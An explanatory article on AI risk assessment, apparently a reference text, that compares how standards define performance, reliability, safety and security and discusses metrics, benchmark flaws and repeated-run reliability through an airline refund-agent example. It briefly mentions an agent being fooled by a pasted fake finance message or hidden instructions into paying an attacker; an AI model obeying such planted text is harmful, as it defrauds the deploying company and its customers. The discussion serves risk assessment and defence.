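# Performance, reliability, safety and security in AI risk assessment

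## Risk assessment and the meaning of the four properties

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of the harms an AI system could cause, how likely each one is and how severe it would be. Companies, regulators and independent auditors carry out these assessments before a system goes into use, and often again while it is running. Much of the evidence they collect concerns four properties. *Performance* is how well the system does its intended task, which testers usually express as an average over test cases. *Reliability* is how dependably it does that task over repeated use, for a stated period and under stated conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm that the system causes to people, property or the environment, including harm it causes while working exactly as specified. *Security* is the system's ability to withstand people who deliberately try to subvert, steal or disable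 it. A related term, *robustness*, means how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change without hostile intent. When an attacker makes the changes, this is called adversarial robustness and is part of security.

An AI system can do well on one of the four properties and badly on another. For example, suppose an airline uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate software tools, to handle refund requests. The agent reads a passenger's message, looks up the booking, applies the fare rules, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to staff.

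Such an agent could perform well but be unreliable. For example, it might decide 95 of 100 test requests correctly but sometimes change its answer when a passenger sends the same request again. It could also be very reliable but unsafe. If the airline has specified that refunding one leg of a trip cancels the whole booking, and the agent always applies that rule, a passenger who claims a refund for a missed outbound flight may only learn while abroad that their flight home was cancelled too. An agent that sends every request to staff would endanger almost nobody but be close to useless. Another might resist every forged receipt and hidden instruction but misread the fare rules. An agent that handles honest requests very well might still pay an attacker who pastes in a fake message from the finance department.

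### The steps of an assessment

Risk assessment usually follows four steps, in the order given by ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. Assessors first set the context, which covers the system's purpose, its users, the people it affects and the criteria for judging its risks. They then identify hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a cancelled return flight that the passenger does not know about. Next, they analyse the risks by estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Finally, they evaluate the risks by comparing those estimates with the criteria and deciding which risks need treatment.

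*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, quantifies the analysis step with a Hazard Risk Index, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity. In one example, a language model's biased output harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

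The likelihood is the less certain of the two numbers. Khlaaf treats the method for estimating it as out of scope and describes the problem as open, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An airline can calculate its payment server's failure rate from years of logs, but it has no comparable record for a model it installed last month.

"Risk" also has a narrower and a wider meaning. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, defines it more broadly, combining the probability of an event with its consequences, which can be good or bad. The narrower definition leaves benefits out of the measurement, so anyone who wants to weigh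 benefits against harms has to do so explicitly.

Khlaaf also separates risk assessment from risk management, though people often confuse the two. Risk management is continuous and covers a whole organisation, including who is accountable for a system, how much money goes to safeguards and who may stop a launch. Risk assessment is the part of it in which assessors identify, evaluate and report the risks of a particular system. An airline can have an active risk committee and a full set of policies even if no one has ever assessed its refund agent.

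### The operating envelope

Any finding about a system holds for certain users, inputs, tools and conditions, which together make up the *operating envelope*. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain, and Khlaaf proposes it for AI systems in general. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not do so in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

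Khlaaf's version describes the envelope under five headings: the application; the people involved, from end users to those whose data the system holds; the parts and interfaces where problems can arise; protected characteristics such as age or disability; and the assets at stake. For the refund agent, the airline might specify passengers who booked directly, messages in English or Spanish, payments up to $500, and access to the booking records and one payment tool. When a storm cancels 400 flights, the volume of messages, their tone and the stakes all change, so test results from an ordinary week are very weak evidence of how the agent will perform.

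Khlaaf concludes that a general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because a model with no stated operating envelope has too many risks to evaluate. The organisation that deploys the model therefore has to do much of the work. NIST observes that developers often do not know how others will use their systems, and that deployers may not recognise how their use differs from what the developer intended.

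The envelope limits what assessors can claim, but a system's behavior outside it still matters. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness to include keeping potential harm to people low when a system operates in an unexpected setting. An assessor of the refund agent would therefore also want to know whether it stops and calls for staff or carries on when a request falls outside the envelope.

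### How the main schemes group the properties

The terms performance, reliability, safety and security are older than modern AI, and the schemes assessors use divide them differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a vocabulary for all kinds of computing systems. NIST's framework, which the agency is now revising, applies specifically to AI. The EU AI Act creates legal duties for providers of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises one group of them as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 25059 is an international quality model for AI systems. Voting on its draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), closed in March 2026, and ISO lists the draft as the replacement for the 2023 edition. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin,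 Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS institute and the University of Bonn.

| Scheme | Performance | Reliability | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues | A separate basic property of a system | Continuity of correct service | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | Confidentiality, integrity and availability combined |
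| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 of NIST | Accuracy, within "valid and reliable" | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time; also within "valid and reliable" | Own heading: no endangering of life, health, property or environment under defined conditions | "Secure and resilient", which includes recovery from attacks |
| EU AI Act, with Article 15 as the European Commission summarises it | Accuracy (Article 15) | No heading of its own; closest is robustness (Article 15) | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) | Cybersecurity (Article 15) |
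| Draft ISO/IEC 25059 from CEN | Correctness, within "functional suitability" | Own heading, which includes robustness | Own heading, which includes fail-safe behaviour and hazard warnings | Own heading, which includes an operator's ability to intervene |
| Fraunhofer catalogue of Poretschkin and colleagues | Within reliability | Quality of the AI component, including robustness | Shares one dimension with security | Shares one dimension with safety |

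Some of these differences can mislead a reader who compares results across schemes. For example, ISO/IEC (2023), the general software standard on which ISO/IEC 25059 builds, uses "performance efficiency" for speed, throughput and economy with resources. A high score under that heading would show that the airline's agent is fast and uses few resources, but not whether its refunds are correct. The general standard did not include safety as a characteristic until its 2023 edition.

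Schemes also differ in how they classify adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model gets them wrong. Poretschkin and colleagues test for them under reliability. ISO/IEC (2022), a draft of the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, also covers adversarial inputs under robustness, which is part of reliability in that model. NIST counts them among common security concerns, and the European Commission puts them under cybersecurity. Someone who takes a reliability result from one scheme and a security result from another may count the same test twice or leave it out. Checking which tests produced each result is safer than relying on the headings. The headings in the Act need particular care because, as the AAI Institute's guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out, the legislators did not clearly define those three terms.

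The shared dimension in the Fraunhofer catalogue is narrower than its title suggests, mainly covering what Poretschkin and colleagues call the embedding, the ordinary software and equipment around the AI component. They leave out safety and security risks that exist even when the application runs without error, because they consider such risks not specific to AI. The cancelled flight home is one of these risks, and an assessor using only this dimension would have no reason to look for it.

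### Safety and alignment

The dispute over the word "safety" also centres on whether it covers harm from a system that works correctly. Much AI writing ties safety to *alignment*, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. For instance, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in alignment with human values.

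Khlaaf regards this as a category mistake. In engineering, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Intent and needs are subjective human values, so a demand for alignment is also a system requirement. Safety engineers instead ask what harm could follow even if the system meets its requirements. In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, a system requirement is that the car take the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. A corresponding safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. This safety requirement protects people who have no part in the car's task. For the refund agent, the system requirement might be to apply the fare rules, and the safety requirement never to cancel a flight that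 the passenger still intends to take.

An obvious reply is that "human values" include not stranding passengers, so an agent with the right values would not strand them, whatever the fare rules said. Khlaaf anticipates this and answers that developers need a risk assessment however good their intentions, because complex systems produce harms that nobody foresaw when writing the specification. Her answer is convincing about method but less decisive about definitions, since it works best against a narrow reading of alignment as doing what the developer or operator wants.

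The two positions are also closer in practice than the argument suggests. Khlaaf's account of safety includes harm from failed attempts to meet the intent, and a model that pursues goals its developers did not want would be one such failure. Avižienis and colleagues also partly address the problem, because they count a service as having failed when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, which could cover the airline's cancellation rule. Better alignment can remove some hazards but does not replace a search for the rest, so evidence that a system follows its developers' intentions is incomplete evidence of safety.

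### Two lines between safety and security

One of the two ways writers separate safety from security is by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) say that safety deals with accidents and unintended behaviour, while security deals with deliberate attacks. They explain why the distinction matters with the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, and a checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets Bob notice. But an attacker, unlike noise, can adapt to this defence by altering the message and computing a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

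Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, while security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. This distinction again leads to different methods. Threat modelling, in which security teams work out how someone might attack a system, is poorly suited to finding the harm that the system does to others.

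The two ways of separating safety from security give the same answer in most cases. A wrongly refused refund is an accident, and the harm runs outwards from the system, so it is a safety matter under both. Theft of the model is a security matter under both. They give different answers for a lightning strike that knocks out the agent's servers. The strike is an accident, which suggests safety, but the harm runs towards the system, which suggests security.

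The more important disagreement is over how to classify deliberate misuse of a working model. For example, a fraudster might open an ordinary account with a general-purpose model and ask it to write convincing emails from an airline's refund desk, in order to collect card numbers. The model works as designed, and nobody has broken into anything. This is a security problem if safety and security are distinguished by intent, because a malicious person is behind it, but a safety problem if they are distinguished by the direction of harm, because the harm flows from the system to the public.

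Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse among security threats, but read strictly, their formal definitions of AI security and AI safety both leave out the fraudster's case. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and the fraudster attacks passengers rather than the system. They define AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes, and the fraudster intends the harm. They also note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety.

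Under the definitions at the start of this section, if the fraudster first has to trick the model into complying, that is a security failure because someone has subverted the system, and the harm the emails do is a safety matter either way. Khlaaf allows for such combinations by treating a threat as one type of hazard, so that a security analysis can feed into a wider safety assessment.

The confusion between safety and security is older than language models. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. SEMA stands for the framework's two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. If an AI developer's teams use different distinctions, they may each leave misuse to the other. The safety team may treat it as a security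 problem because the intent is malicious, while the security team may treat it as a safety problem because the system is harming its environment. The EU AI Act partly avoids the question of labels by requiring providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, as *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains.

### From failure to harm

A *failure* is an event in which a system does not do what its specification requires within stated limits. Sources disagree about whether a *fault* or an *error* comes first in the events leading to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues say that a fault causes an error, which is an incorrect internal state, and that a failure occurs when the error reaches the service that users receive. Khlaaf follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human mistake, a fault is the resulting defect in the software, and a failure can occur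 when the system encounters the fault.

Suppose a clerk enters a 42-hour refund deadline in the fare table when the rule allows 24. Avižienis and colleagues would call the wrong entry a fault, which lies dormant until a request depends on it. An error occurs when the agent loads the wrong deadline. If the passenger cancelled after ten hours, the decision is still correct and no failure follows. A failure does follow if the passenger cancelled after thirty hours, because the agent pays a refund it should have refused. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures.

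A failure is still not a harm. Two stages lie between them. In the first, the failure creates a hazard: the agent cancels the wrong booking, and the cancellation takes effect in the airline's system. In the second, the hazard leads to harm: the passenger arrives at the airport and cannot fly. Written as probabilities for a single request:

P(harm through failure) = P(failure) × P(hazard, given the failure) × P(harm, given the hazard and the failure)

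Safeguards can act at either stage. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, the software surrounding the AI component in an application can check the component's outputs for consistency, provide a backup and intercept a failure before it has any effect. At the second stage, someone has to notice the hazard and undo it. According to ISO/IEC, the key to such intervention is to observe the system's state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. For the airline, this could mean a daily list of unusual cancellations and a clerk with authority to restore bookings.

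Some invented figures show how much the risk depends on these layers. Suppose the agent fails on 1 request in 100, an automatic check misses 1 in 10 of those failures, and staff fail to correct 1 in 5 of the remaining hazards in time. Harm then results from 2 requests in 10,000. Without the automatic check, it would result from 20 in 10,000, and halving the agent's failure rate would reduce that only to 10. Two airlines could therefore buy the same model, with the same test scores, and expose their passengers to very different risks if their checks and staff responses differ.

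The multiplication gives an accurate estimate only if its middle terms are accurate. If the automatic check reads the same faulty fare table as the agent, it will approve the wrong decisions that the table causes, and its miss rate for those cases will be close to 100%. An attacker will look for requests that the check lets through, so a miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to hostile use. Harm can also occur without any failure. If 1 correctly handled request in 500 triggers the rule that cancels the flight home, and staff again fail to repair 1 in 5 of these cases, the correct decisions add nearly 4 harms per 10,000 requests, twice as many as the failures. A check that compares the agent's decisions with the airline's rules would catch none of these harms.

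For these reasons, safety engineers give a safeguard its own target, which Khlaaf describes as a maximum probability that it fails when needed. A simple rule in conventional software, such as a block on cancelling any flight within 48 hours of departure, is far easier to hold to such a target than the model is. Engineers can inspect the rule's code, test it exhaustively and sometimes prove that it works. Khlaaf finds that these techniques do not yet carry over to machine-learning models.

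## Measuring performance

The failure rate in such a calculation comes from a performance test. To design one for the refund agent, testers collect a set of requests, decide the right outcome for each, and choose a *metric*, the formula that converts the results into a score. The simplest metric is the share of requests the agent decides correctly. Alternatives include the share of valid claims it pays and the share of its payments that go to valid claims. An agent that approved every request would score 100% on the share of valid claims paid, no matter how many invalid claims it also paid.

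Choosing a metric involves a judgement about risk, because the metric determines which mistakes lower the score and by how much. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts what price a customer will accept. If its predictions are too high, the business may lose customers, and if they are too low, it may lose revenue. A metric that averages the size of the errors treats the two as equally bad. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, has a similar example about hiring software. An employer who fears missing strong candidates needs a different metric from one who mainly wants to filter out weak ones.

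### Accuracy and the base rate

Medical screening shows how far apart the common metrics can be. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 50 of them have. Four metrics describe how well the test does:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all people whom the test classifies correctly.
- *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of ill people for whom the test raises an alarm.
- *Specificity* is the share of healthy people to whom the test gives the all-clear.
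- *Positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of alarms that are right.

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

The test finds 45 of the 50 ill people but also raises about 498 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Its accuracy is about 95%. A system that always answers "healthy" would classify 9,950 of the 10,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%, but would find none of the ill people.

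Piorkowski and colleagues want any metric used for risk assessment to be monotonic, meaning that the score rises when the system improves. Accuracy fails that requirement here, because replacing the useless system, which always answers "healthy", with the real test lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. The test avoids 45 missed cases but adds 498 false alarms, and accuracy counts both kinds of error as equally bad. The test is the better choice only if a missed case is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and performance tests cannot measure how bad each error is.

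Positive predictive value also depends on the *base rate*, the share of cases in which the condition is present. Suppose the airline buys a filter for forged receipts with the same sensitivity and specificity as the medical test. In a vendor test with equal numbers of forged and genuine receipts, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. If only 1 in 200 of the airline's receipts is forged, about 8% of its alarms would be correct, and the clerks who check them would spend most of their time on honest passengers.

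### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen metric gives only an estimate, because testers try a system on a sample of cases. The refund agent decided 95 of 100 test requests correctly, and another 100 requests would probably have given a slightly different score. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

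The agent's standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% *confidence interval*, here from about 91% to 99%. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Testers can also calculate an interval by bootstrapping, in which they repeatedly draw new samples from their data and recompute the metric each time.

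Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases, because *n* is under a square root. If a rival agent decided 92 of another 100 requests correctly, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 4 points in the rival's favour to 10 points against it, so the airline could not tell which agent was better. The primer recommends calculating the necessary sample size before the study, based on the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

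In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) pointed out that testers often don't make clear which quantity they are estimating. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on the larger population of similar questions. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes from variation in the model's answers when it repeats a question. For generalized accuracy, testers must also allow for the chance that the benchmark's questions were unusually easy or hard, so the interval is wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The airline needs generalized accuracy because its future requests will differ from those 100.

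NIST proposes narrowing the intervals with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method requires more assumptions than a simple average, although testers can check some of those assumptions. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models.

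A closely related model appears in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in May 2026. It gives each AI model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the probability of success as follows:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. On a rescaled version of this ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the 51-point difference is about 54 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

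### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, CAISI also released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on how to run such tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, writes that the draft advises testers to record what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the quality of interest directly or by proxy. It also advises them to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope. The draft recommends automated benchmarks mainly for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay stable over time, and describes them as less suitable for subjective tasks or work that a system shares with people.

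The guidance is voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST listed no final version among the centre's updates up to November. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton, argues that accuracy is a necessary but insufficient objective and asks NIST to include reliability.

The International Network's guidance builds on the draft with practical detail. Testers often adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model. If they do this on the questions used for the final score, the score will be too high. The International Network calls tuning and scoring on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. It also recommends choosing summary statistics to fit the purpose, such as the mean for typical performance and worst-case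 figures for risk assessment.

### Why a score may not predict use

If a test measures the wrong quantity, adding more questions of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the error. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its users think it measures. NIST illustrates the issue with claims about a system's mathematical reasoning that are based on its accuracy at answering maths problems.

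The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. Hidden tests then check the change. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 problems for unfair ones, and developers soon used it as a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, announced that the company had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

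One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. The audit covered only a selection of hard problems, but the flawed ones still amount to about 82 of the 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real progress to show.

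The other reason was *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text. Google's model could do this when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the items, but it does not show how much of their scores came from memory.

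Tests that developers cannot see help answer that question, though the results can be hard to interpret. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may have widened because of contamination, or because a harder test separates strong models from weaker ones. GPT-5.4 mini fell by slightly more than DeepSeek's model, from 73% to 41%. NIST has since started a wider programme of tests on unseen data, as Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will initially cover models that process both images and text.

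Replacing the benchmark was also difficult. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed, so the errors could lower or raise scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

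Even accurate tests would measure only part of a software developer's job. Brand and Denain, of the research organisation Epoch AI, note that SWE-bench Verified concentrates on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. In real projects, a maintainer also reviews each proposed change before merging it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the bug.

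Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore expressed each model's approval rate as a percentage of that human rate. This still left a gap of 24 percentage points between the automated scores and the maintainers' decisions, with a standard error of 2.7. The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which with 47 changes is about 13 points either way. The gap is convincing, but its size is less certain than the reported error suggests. METR also stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback, and that the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

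Some newer benchmarks try to grade AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. This score is closer to what a software company wants to know than the share of tests passed, but it still covers only the kinds of project in the benchmark.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The most direct way to find out how a system performs in use is to compare real work with and without it. Gommers and colleagues did this for breast cancer screening in a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*, *The Lancet*, January 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images in the standard way. In the other, AI software scored the images for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. The women were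 assigned to groups at random, so differences between the groups' results are unlikely to reflect differences between the women.

A screening test's sensitivity depends on how many cancers it misses, which cannot be known at the time of screening. The trial's researchers therefore also recorded *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The news service ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results from the trial had also shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

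Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it even if AI made no difference. The result doesn't show that AI had no effect, because interval cancers are rare and even a trial of this size records too few to estimate the effect precisely. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was *non-inferior*, or not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it met that standard on interval cancers. All these figures describe radiologists working with the software in a Swedish screening programme. A hospital that let the software read mammograms alone would be outside the trial's operating envelope and would need separate evidence.

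## Measuring reliability

A performance score is an average over many cases, usually with one attempt at each. An airline that plans to run its refund agent every day also needs to know how often the agent will fail over weeks of work. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. If *T* is the time until the first failure, the reliability over a period *t* is:

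R(t) = P(T > t)

Engineers can count the period in hours, miles or requests. A high success rate per request can still mean low reliability over a day. If an agent decides 95% of requests correctly, handles 200 requests a day and makes errors independently, the probability of a whole day without an error is 0.95²⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 29,000. The reliability figure also depends heavily on which events count as failures. The airline might accept a few wrongly refused refunds a day but almost no wrongly cancelled flights.

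### What a reliability claim needs

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. They define failure to include wrong results, unacceptable behaviour such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, and correct answers that follow from unsound reasoning. An agent succeeds if it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person, so a refund agent that lacks a fare class succeeds by passing the request to staff and fails by guessing, even if it guesses correctly. The rule about unsound reasoning is hard to apply because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

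Evidence of reliability should come from both tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. It applies only to the configuration that was tested or monitored. If the vendor updates the model, or the airline edits the agent's instructions or connects a new tool, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and the causes, warning signs and controls for each. They look for failures at four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. A wrong prediction is a component failure, endless retries are a loop failure, and an action beyond the agent's authority is a conduct failure. At the network level, one agent may omit a critical fact when it hands work to another. Testing the parts separately is not enough,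 because the system can fail even when no single part appears to have failed. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that the classical probability can yet be calculated for AI agents in general. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance all the requests, web pages and tools that a general assistant will encounter, and its surroundings keep changing. They therefore propose measuring behaviour as a working substitute. The problem is smaller for the airline, which can state its agent's operating envelope.

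### Success once and success every time

The same language model can give different answers to the same request, so testers run each task several times. They then report either how often at least one of *k* runs succeeds, known as pass@k, or how often all *k* succeed, known as pass^k. For a task with success probability *p* and independent runs:

P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

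P(success in all k runs) = p^k

If a system succeeds on 90% of runs, eight independent runs will all succeed only 43% of the time, but at least one will succeed almost every time. A programmer who can generate eight versions of a program and keep one that works cares about getting at least one success. The airline cares about the chance that all eight succeed, because each passenger gets one decision and a second attempt does not undo a payment.

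*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) recommends calculating these figures for each task and then averaging them. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs across 100 tasks. If the first has a 90% chance on every task, it will pass all eight runs on about 43 of them. If the second always solves the same 90 tasks and never the other ten, it will pass all eight on 90. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because the airline can find the ten problem cases and send them to staff.

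Small samples also distort the estimate. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs of a task, raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. The unbiased method instead takes the share of all possible groups of eight from those 20 runs that contain no failure, which is 35%. Milletarì and Kundu show that the simpler calculation is too high on average.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work much like the airline's in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their 507 tasks include refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. An agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools. A program then checks that the right records have changed and no others. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing tasks, also reports success over repeated runs.

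| Test | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Kimi K3 | 8 | 29% | 0% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 28% | 18% |

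On the auditing tasks, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini's successes are far more repeatable. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of passing each run on every task, it would pass all eight runs only about 5% of the time. It actually did so on 44% of tasks, which shows that its failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Retries can also make a model look much better than it is. For example, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the business tasks at least once in 20 runs.

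The gap between average and repeated success is sometimes narrower. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a set of 467 long tasks that use software interfaces, the strongest models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when all five runs had to succeed, while GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 26.3 points. The models differed mostly in how consistently they succeeded, since they completed between 85.4% and 92.3% of tasks in at least one of five runs, but between 42.2% and 86.1% in all five.

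Which model is better can depend on whether the user needs it to succeed at least once or every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A model's overall score can also be stable while its results on individual tasks vary. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score from run to run, yet its results on the same task varied more than any other model's. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time, a difference that a single run could not have shown.

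Repeating tasks does not replace testing more of them. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the uncertainty in the average has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within a task) / (M × N)

Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 results as independent, but 7.3 when they accounted for the results coming from only 20 tasks.

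### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Repeated success is one part of a wider set of measurements by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries assess reliability, and derived twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the first three groups, and safety is scored separately.

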